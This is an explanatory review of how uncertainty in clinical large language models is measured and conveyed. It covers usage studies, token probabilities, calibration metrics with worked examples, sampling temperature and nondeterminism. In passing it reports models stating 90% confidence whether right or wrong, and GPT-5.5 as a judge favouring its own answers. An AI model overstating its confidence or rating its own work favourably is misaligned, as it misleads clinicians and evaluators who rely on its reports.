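# Explaining uncertainty in large language models used for clinical decision support

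## Clinical language models and what uncertainty means for them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations to help them decide. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces its history through the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which imitated specialists' reasoning with hand-written rules, to later systems that learned from data and presented their output as recommendations or alerts. Chatting with a large language model (LLM) is very different from using any of these systems. A clinician types a question in ordinary language and soon receives several paragraphs in reply, also in ordinary language. An LLM writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far.

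Some replies from clinical language models are wrong, and these tend to read as smoothly as the correct ones. Uncertainty quantification attaches a number or set to a model's output to show how likely the output is to be wrong. A bare number is rarely enough for a clinician. Explaining uncertainty means estimating it, identifying its source (such as a missing blood test or a drug that hardly appeared in the model's training text), and conveying both in a form that a busy person can act on.

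### What clinicians use them for

The largest body of evidence on use comes from OpenEvidence, a US company whose platform answers clinical questions. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes its method as retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a curated collection of medical literature, then passes the results to an LLM, which writes an answer with citations. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026, the platform grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The users in the study were US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. About half of their queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. Diagnosis accounted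 for 13.9%. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order among 620 questions that physicians sent to the platform in one week of June 2026. Questions about therapeutics and toxicity were the most common, followed by evaluation and management, then diagnosis and prognosis.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the *JAMA* study, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The data cover only use, not whether the answers were right. The post also notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties, with emergency medicine the highest. This matters a good deal for uncertainty, because a cardiologist who can often spot a bad answer about a heart drug unaided is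 much less able to spot one about a rash.

Proposing diagnoses is a more prominent use in interviews. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, held between March and June 2026. The trainees most often mentioned using AI for differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Questions about medication were also common. These trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference product, so they may ask different tools different questions. The exact ranking deserves little weight because it comes from 17 people describing their own habits. Most of them had encountered hallucinations, meaning fluent generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it claims to report, such as fabricated references.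 To guard against these, they checked guidelines and relied on their own expertise. One trainee pointed out that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Users without that knowledge are at risk of overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

LLMs also summarize patient records. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. In the same 2026 survey, 39% reported using it to summarize research and standards of care, and 17% to help with diagnosis. The questions covered all kinds of AI, not just LLMs, though LLMs now write most prose summaries. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that a newer survey by Doximity, a physicians' network, put daily AI use at more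 than half of US physicians.

The evidence that these models' answers help physicians is mixed but not bad. Rahdari and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 92 practising physicians, in which those who could consult GPT-4, a 2023 model, planned patients' management better than those with only conventional resources. They also cite a trial of clinical reasoning that found no significant gain. On newer systems, Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers blind, on questions from their own specialties. OpenEvidence beat three general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. An earlier comparison, with 12 physicians from one institution, had favoured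 the general-purpose models. Both comparisons rank systems, so a physician cannot use either to estimate how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

### How the text comes about

An LLM produces an answer one token at a time. The software first splits the text so far (the question, any retrieved passages and any part of the answer already written) into tokens. The model then computes a probability, called the token probability, for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. For example, if the answer so far is "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary", the model might give "embolism" a probability of 0.71, "oedema" 0.12 and "fibrosis" 0.03, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the random choices are. The software then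 adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for an answer of a few hundred words.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text before it, but the physician wants to know how likely the diagnosis is to be correct.

An older kind of tool, a classifier, might take a hospital patient's vital signs and laboratory values and output "sepsis risk 0.23". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The classifier has two possible outcomes, sepsis or no sepsis within a stated period, and 0.23 is the probability it assigns to sepsis. Anyone with the hospital's records can check this number by counting how many patients who scored around 0.23 went on to develop sepsis. If 5 in 100 did, the score is far too high, and the hospital can correct it.

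Given the same patient, an LLM might write that the picture is concerning for early sepsis and recommend blood cultures, fluids and a named antibiotic. This answer contains no number to check, and it makes at least four claims, any one of which could be wrong while the others are right. As Testoni and Calixto (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap*, a multiple-choice question has a finite set of answers, and one can work out a probability for each. An open question can be answered with any string of text, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities.

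### What there is to be unsure about

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman becomes breathless four days after a hip replacement. Her doctor asks an LLM with access to the hospital record what is causing it and what to do. The reply is fluent and sensible, but the doctor could still doubt it for several quite different reasons.

She might doubt it because the patient's condition is unclear. Breathlessness after surgery fits a clot in the lung, pneumonia or heart failure, and without a scan the record may not show which. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself, for example from missing findings or an ambiguous question. No improvement to the model can reduce it, but a CT scan or a better-worded question can, so the textbooks that often call it irreducible are a little misleading in medicine. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) attributes it to vague wording in users'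 questions, and cites evidence that the common methods for measuring total uncertainty perform significantly worse when the question is ambiguous.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and better training or sources could reduce it. For example, a model may recommend a dose of an anticoagulant, a drug against clots, for a patient with severe kidney disease. That combination may have been rare in the training text, or the guideline may have changed after training ended. Retrieval can partly reduce this uncertainty by adding the current guideline to the model's input, but it cannot fill gaps in the patient's own information, such as a missing scan.

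The reply might also open with a short summary of the patient's record, such as "no known allergies, takes aspirin, kidney function stable since March." Each item is a claim about what the record contains, and a doctor who has not reread the whole chart cannot tell whether the model copied it, garbled it or made it up. Faithfulness to the record differs from truth. If the chart wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false. If the chart doesn't mention allergies and the summary includes one that the patient happens to have, the summary is true but unfaithful, and the doctor should not trust it more for being true. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits predictions about an unknown fact. It does not obviously cover errors about the record, because anyone can look up what the chart contains.

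Some evidence suggests that LLMs are weak at working with clinical records. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites BRIDGE, a benchmark that tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest proprietary models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical documentation. This result concerns general performance on such tasks rather than faithfulness specifically, and newer models have been released since.

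A doctor's next step depends on the source of the uncertainty. She may need to order a scan, consult a guideline or go back to the chart, and a reply tagged "70% confident" doesn't help her choose. She may not want the tag either. Rahdari and colleagues observed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex written cases with AI support. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and preferred visual displays of the reasoning that matched how they themselves think. In free conversation with an LLM, they tended to scan the output for a single confirming cue and move on. The sample was small, but the findings suggest that printing a percentage under each answer is not enough.

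### How to tell whether a confidence score is any good

If a method attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every answer, the score can be judged on calibration and discrimination, which are largely independent. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If the score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

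In a small example of how researchers measure both, experts have marked 100 answers as right or wrong, and the method has given each answer one of two confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

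$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right| = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. In practice, confidence scores take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins; Testoni and Calixto use ten. An ECE of zero is perfect. An ECE of 0.10, which means the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average, is tolerable.

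The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.90 costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.60 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. So

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{35(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 30(0.16) + 20(0.36)}{100} = 0.245$$

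The Brier score, for which zero is again perfect, reflects discrimination as well as calibration. A score of 0.245 should raise suspicion, because a method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones there are 2,275 pairs. In 35 × 20 = 700 of them the right answer has 0.90 and the wrong one 0.60. In 30 × 15 = 450 it is the other way round. The remaining 1,125 are ties. That gives

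$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{700 + 0.5 \times 1125}{2275} \approx 0.55$$

which is barely better than tossing a coin.

For a clinician, the low AUROC is the main problem. If a department double-checks every answer marked 60% and accepts the rest, it reviews 50 answers and catches 20 of the 35 errors. Reviewing 50 answers at random would catch 17 or 18 on average. The other 15 errors are among the answers marked 90%, which the department accepts unchecked because of their high confidence label.

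Better calibration would not help the department catch more errors. If it relabelled every 90% as 70%, the share of those answers that are correct, ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.225. But AUROC would not change, because the answers would stay in the same order, and the same check would catch the same 20 errors. If the department marked all 100 answers 65%, calibration over this set would still be perfect, but the score would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

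A method can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. If it gave 0.3 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, it would have an AUROC of 1 but could have an ECE above 0.5. This failure is easier to fix. With enough marked answers from the same kind of case, a hospital can convert the scores into better probabilities, whereas no conversion that keeps the order can raise an AUROC of 0.55.

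In real models too, a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still be poorly calibrated. Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on 1,810 exam-style clinical questions. One score they used was semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. On that score, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. It also answered only about half of the questions correctly in common specialties such as cardiology and neurology. In paediatrics, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, answered about 89% of questions correctly but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which answered about 85% correctly. A hospital that chooses the model with the best exam marks may therefore get a worse confidence score. The results also varied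 by specialty and question type, so an average over all of medicine may not hold on a particular ward.

These calculations require someone to have marked each answer right or wrong. Testoni and Calixto have the models include the letter of a multiple-choice option in a long answer, and a program compares that letter with the answer key, but real questions have no key. In the study by Feng and colleagues, two physicians judging the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time. Their agreement beyond chance, on a measure where 100% is perfect, was 23% to 38% for four of the five criteria and 9% for how easy an answer was to verify. LLMs were not an easy substitute for physicians as judges, because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers and its rankings of the four systems correlated negatively with the physicians' rankings. A paragraph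 of advice can also have the diagnosis right and the dose wrong, so it can't be marked right or wrong as a whole until someone decides what is being judged.

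## Why the probability of a text is not the probability that it is right

An LLM computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) describes this product, sometimes adjusted for length, as one of the most natural and widely used confidence scores for generated text. However, it measures how likely the model was to write exactly these words in this order, which is different from how likely the text is to be right.

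### From tokens to a whole answer

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. In the earlier example, the model gave "embolism" a probability of 0.71 after "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary". If it had given "pulmonary" 0.42 one step before, the two words together would have a probability of 0.42 × 0.71, or about 0.30.

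A product of several hundred such numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds logarithms instead. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is that sum with its sign reversed, written in *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) as

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A low NLL means a probable text. Developers train LLMs by making this same quantity small on existing text.

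Every extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1, so long answers get low scores whatever they contain. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.60, and a hundred have about 0.006. If this probability were shown as confidence, a doctor who asked for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis would see it drop from 60% to under 1%, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

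The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \exp\left\{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right\}$$

For the hundred tokens this gives 0.95 again. Perplexity is the reciprocal, $1/\bar{p}$, which is about 1.05 here. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists it among the scores that need only one answer. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model was, in effect, choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means it had no real choice. Average token probability is the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities.

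These averages fix the length problem, but they also hide a single low-probability token among many high-probability ones. The third of the invented answers below contains a dose to which the model gave a probability of only 0.10.

| Answer | Whole-text probability | NLL | Length-normalised probability | Perplexity | Average token probability | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
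| 10 tokens at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens at 0.95 | 0.006 | 5.13 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99, the dose at 0.10 | 0.037 | 3.30 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The answer with the uncertain dose looks safer than the other long answer in every column except the last. The lowest token probability does reflect the uncertainty about the dose. However, token probability is also low at places where the model could have written "but" instead of "however", and a long text nearly always has a few such places. On clinical questions, Testoni and Calixto found negligible differences between using the average, the lowest and the highest token probability.

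The averages also depend on how the software splits words into tokens. A long drug name may take four or five tokens, and once the first one or two are in place, the rest are close to certain. Those near-certain tokens raise the average even though the only real choice was which drug to name.

### A dose weighs no more than a comma

If the dose in the third answer had a probability of 0.99 and a comma had 0.10, every number in that row would stay the same, because the formulas contain no term for what a token means or what happens to the patient if it is wrong.

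A further problem is that a realistic reply makes several claims, and one score for the whole reply cannot show that some are better supported than others. For example, a reply about a 71-year-old woman who becomes breathless after a hip replacement might name pulmonary embolism, recommend a CT scan, propose an anticoagulant with a dose, and mention that her kidney function is stable. The model may have had strong grounds for the scan and almost none for the dose.

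*Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* prompts the LLM to focus on the relevant tokens in its own answer, then gives those tokens more weight in the answer's likelihood score. This should help when a short factual answer sits inside a longer sentence. The method still produces one score for the whole answer, so a reply with several claims needs methods that score each claim separately.

### Several ways to write one diagnosis

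Suppose the doctor asks for the diagnosis alone. The model would write "pulmonary embolism" with probability 0.30, "PE" with probability 0.20 and "a pulmonary embolus" with probability 0.10. All three mean the same thing, so the probability that the model names this diagnosis is 0.60. The score attached to the text covers only the wording that the software prints, so it is at most 0.30, and it is 0.20 if the software prints "PE".

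Text scores can mislead a hospital that compares answers across patients. For a man with a swollen toe, the model might write "gout" with probability 0.50, and gout has hardly any other name. The text score then ranks the gout answer (0.50) above the embolism answer (0.30), although the model gives embolism a higher probability overall (0.60) than gout. Diseases with abbreviations and variant spellings therefore look more doubtful than diseases with one short name, for reasons unrelated to medicine. Length normalisation doesn't fix this. If "pulmonary embolism" is two tokens, its normalised score is the square root of 0.30, about 0.55, while "PE" as a single token stays at 0.20.

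*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) states that varied outputs should count as uncertainty only when their meanings differ. With a complete list of possible answers and their probabilities, software could apply this principle by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing.

Such a list exists for an exam question with four options, but not for free text. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, note that modern vocabularies hold well over a hundred thousand tokens, so there are more than $10^{25}$ possible five-token answers. A probability like the 0.60 for pulmonary embolism in the invented example therefore cannot be computed exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate it by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning.

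Aichberger and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured from a single text, the most likely one. They start from scoring rules, which are formulas that penalise a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. The most common, the logarithmic score, leads to a measure of uncertainty that averages over all possible texts. The zero-one score depends only on whether the outcome was the forecast's top choice, and it leads to a much simpler measure, one minus the probability of the most likely text. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability instead gives the text's negative log-likelihood, which ranks answers in the same order.

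Nobody can search all the texts to find the most likely one, so they approximate it with greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most probable token at every step. The resulting score is

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \left(\max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text if that text starts with a less likely token and continues with near-certain ones. To see how often this matters, Aichberger and colleagues built artificial models with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers four tokens long, so that they could check all 160,000 possible texts. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum. They also advise against length normalisation, because a normalised score is a worse approximation to the quantity their theory calls for. However, G-NLL doesn't correct for the effects of wording or long answers, which limits where it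 works.

### Likely text and frequent disease

Even when an answer is short and has no synonyms, its token probability measures how likely the text is, not whether the answer is correct. If a guideline lowered a recommended dose after a model's training ended, the model may still give the old dose a probability of 0.97, which would accurately reflect the documents it learned from. Aichberger and colleagues make the same caveat about consistent but inaccurate training data. Their theory also includes a term for epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what other models equally compatible with the training data would have answered. Most methods leave this term out because estimating it would mean averaging over models with billions of parameters each.

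A token probability can also easily be mistaken for disease risk. The chance that a patient has a disease, before a test result comes back, is called the pre-test probability. A 20% chance of pneumonia calls for different action from a 90% chance. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether an LLM's token probabilities could serve as pre-test probabilities.

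One study used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and established who had sepsis (43%), an arrhythmia (16%) or congestive heart failure (11%). The researchers used a template to turn each patient's vital signs, laboratory values and nursing assessments into a sentence. They gave this sentence to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, with a question such as "Does the patient have sepsis?" and the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". They then converted each model's raw scores for the two letters into probabilities and used the probability of "Yes" as the patient's estimated risk. Because the reply was a single letter, the answer's length, its wording and the number of possible texts could not affect this estimate.

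The scores were still no better than chance at ranking patients with the disease above patients without it. AUROC measures this ranking, with 0.5 meaning chance, and token probabilities averaged 0.499 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519). The predicted probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so a patient in septic shock and a patient with a normal blood count would get practically the same number. Asking the models to state a percentage did no better, with an average AUROC of 0.509. A conventional classifier that combined many small decision trees and was trained on the same structured records beat both methods on all three diseases.

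For sepsis, the token probabilities nevertheless had an ECE of 0.07 with either model, slightly better than the classifier's 0.09. For heart failure, their ECE was 0.21 with Mistral and 0.25 with Llama, against 0.10 for the classifier. A constant guess of 0.33 produces much the same pattern, because it is 10 points from the sepsis rate of 43% and 22 points from the heart failure rate of 11%. The sepsis score looks good only because sepsis was common in this group.

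Gao and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers an LLM uses to represent a text internally. For sepsis, it performed nearly as well as the classifier that used the raw records. The embeddings evidently contained information about the patient that the probability of the letter A did not reflect. The comparison is a little unfair to the LLMs, because both classifiers learned from labelled patients at this hospital while the LLMs saw no examples. But this difference matters in practice, because general text doesn't contain the rate of sepsis among deteriorating patients on a given ward. Both LLMs are now old, and newer ones may well be better at separating sick patients from healthier ones, but they would still need local data to get the level of risk right.

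### Why the signal works on exams

Token probabilities do much better at spotting wrong answers to exam questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Three of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and six were open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Each model had to reply in a fixed sentence with the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the token probability of the letter.

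For every model, token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. The models typically stated a confidence of 90 or more whether they were right or wrong.

For each model, Bentegeac and colleagues also found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of GPT-4o's answers above its cut-off, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below. Since GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, a reader who checked only the answers below the cut-off would review about 28% of all answers and catch about 87% of the errors. This is a far better result than the department in the earlier example got, but it is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same questions.

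The probabilities are not safe to show a doctor as they stand. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, and Llama 3.1-70b's was 99%. A Llama answer at 97% therefore falls below the cut-off, in a group of which only 59% were right. Most of the smaller models were badly overconfident on this measure too. The probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones less well where the models had less knowledge. On licensing questions from mainland China, the AUROC fell to 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b and 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that Chinese text was scarce in the models' training data.

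As a secondary analysis, the researchers computed perplexity over the whole reply, which was a fixed sentence pattern containing a letter and a number. For Llama 3.1-70b, this gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter alone. Including the other tokens made the score worse even though the wording was fixed, which hints at what happens outside multiple choice.

Free-text answers contain many more such tokens. *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-70B and Llama3-70B on 418 questions from the same US exam database, with the options removed so that the models had to write the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers added 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 scenarios of their own. Two physicians marked each answer independently,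 and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also scored each answer by its average and its lowest token probability.

Most of these scores were below an AUROC of 0.7, the level that Savage and colleagues had set as acceptable. On diagnosis, only GPT-3.5 reached 0.7, and the newer GPT-4 and Llama3 did worse than their predecessors. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.82 on the exam letters. The two studies used different question sets and marking, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.12 for the same family of model.

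Aichberger and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although their questions were not medical. They had six models answer trivia questions, elementary maths problems and questions people had typed into Google, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. When another LLM judged correctness in both cases, the AUROC of G-NLL was between 0.70 and 0.73 for short phrases and between 0.56 and 0.65 for full sentences. Its average across all their tests was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best method based on ten sampled answers. The sampling methods also did worse on full sentences, where none exceeded 0.63. So some of the loss arises because longer answers are harder to judge and to score with any method.

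G-NLL did not keep its advantage on clinical questions. Testoni and Calixto found that G-NLL and average token probability both ranked their models' long answers poorly and were poorly calibrated, although G-NLL did somewhat better on one recent reasoning model, s1.1-32B. The cause is fairly clear from their set-up, which judged whether an answer was right only by the letter of the chosen option but calculated the score from every token of the explanation around it.

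A multiple-choice answer avoids most of this problem because it is a single token with no synonyms and only a few known alternatives. A model that has learned the relevant fact puts almost all the probability on one letter. Otherwise the probability tends to spread over several letters, as Bentegeac and colleagues found when they looked at wrong answers. In free text, the same uncertainty may affect only one token in two hundred, or it may appear as a choice between two phrasings of the same advice. A hospital should therefore not take an AUROC of 0.87 on exam letters as evidence that token probabilities will identify incorrect paragraphs. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to textual answers.

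### When the probabilities are hidden

Many hospitals could not compute these scores for the models they use. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because neither company's programming interface then returned token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to running software written for OpenAI's models on Claude, lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored". The software receives an answer without the probabilities or an error message.

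According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model returns token probabilities only when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none". Requests for them fail at any other setting, and always fail with the original GPT-5 models. Reasoning here means text the model generates before its answer, and OpenAI recommends more of it for harder problems. A developer building a diagnostic tool on GPT-5.2 therefore cannot get both reasoning and token probabilities from the same request.

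Access to token probabilities alone might not help much with reasoning models. The reasoning usually states the answer before the final response begins, so the last few tokens are close to certain even if the reasoning switched between answers earlier. Bentegeac and colleagues expect these models to make uncertainty harder to estimate, for the related reason that the decision no longer rests on a single token.

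A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can read every token probability. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to the black-box access that a closed commercial model allows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of access in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, using records from more than 6,000 patients and ten prediction tasks. For black-box models such as GPT-4, they could not use token probabilities, so they reduced uncertainty by combining several predictions and asking for several outcomes in one prompt. A doctor using a closed chatbot also sees only the text, so any confidence score must come from asking the model again or asking it how sure it is.

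## How hallucination and random sampling distort confidence

A doctor who asks a closed chatbot for a diagnosis sees one of several answers the model could have produced. The wording may be identical whether the model gave that diagnosis a probability of 60% or 99%.

### What temperature does

At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities with a formula that *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of bias in how LLMs explain childhood obesity, writes as

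$$P(x_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $x_i$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1.

Suppose each diagnosis is a single token, and for the woman who becomes breathless after a hip replacement, the model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.6, pneumonia 0.3 and heart failure 0.1. Setting $T = 0.5$ raises each probability to the power 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit.

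| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0 |
| Chance that the printed diagnosis is right | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes that the probabilities at $T = 1$ match how often such patients have each disease. If they do, a low temperature is sensible because the software prints the best guess more often. But 40 in 100 of these patients would still have something other than an embolism, and at $T = 0$ the doctor would read "pulmonary embolism" for all of them. She would read the same words for a patient whose embolism had a probability of 0.99. Lowering the temperature removes the variation that might have alerted her, but does not reduce the uncertainty about the patient. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic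 Accuracy* raises the related concern that, for clinical notes, a low temperature may favour the most probable diagnoses and overlook rarer ones.

Software often narrows the choice further by discarding all but the most likely tokens before drawing one. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* describes 912,000 answers to diagnostic cases, collected at a temperature of 0.5 with each token drawn from the 30 most likely. The researchers wanted to avoid incoherent text but keep enough variation to measure. Under such settings, repeated answers to the same question will disagree less than the model's own probabilities imply.

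### Different answers at temperature zero

At $T = 0$, a model should in principle always give the same answer to the same question, yet its answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

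The order changes because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its long sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the answer a doctor receives can depend slightly on traffic.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. A hospital running an open model could accept the slower speed to get repeatable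 answers, but this would not make the answers more likely to be right.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. In the embolism example, 0.6 and 0.3 are too far apart for rounding alone to change the diagnosis. But a near-tie between two harmless phrasings can change the rest of the text, as happened with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. Variation at temperature zero is therefore a poor measure of clinical uncertainty, because the wording can vary between runs while a seriously doubtful diagnosis stays the same.

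Random variation between repeated answers can change their clinical content. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, wrote 100 fictional cases of chronic kidney disease and asked four models which kidney-protecting drugs each patient was missing. Each model answered every case three times at temperature zero, with identical prompts. To exclude differences in wording, the researchers compared only the classes of drug identified as missing. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent, with all three answers agreeing in 89% of cases, followed by GPT-5.4 at 82%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 81% and DeepSeek R1 at 60%. In five cases, DeepSeek R1 gave three different answers. The prompt included the eligibility criteria for two of the three drug classes, which should have made agreement easier. Yeh and colleagues suggest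 that small early differences can grow more in DeepSeek R1 because it writes long reasoning before answering, though they did not test this.

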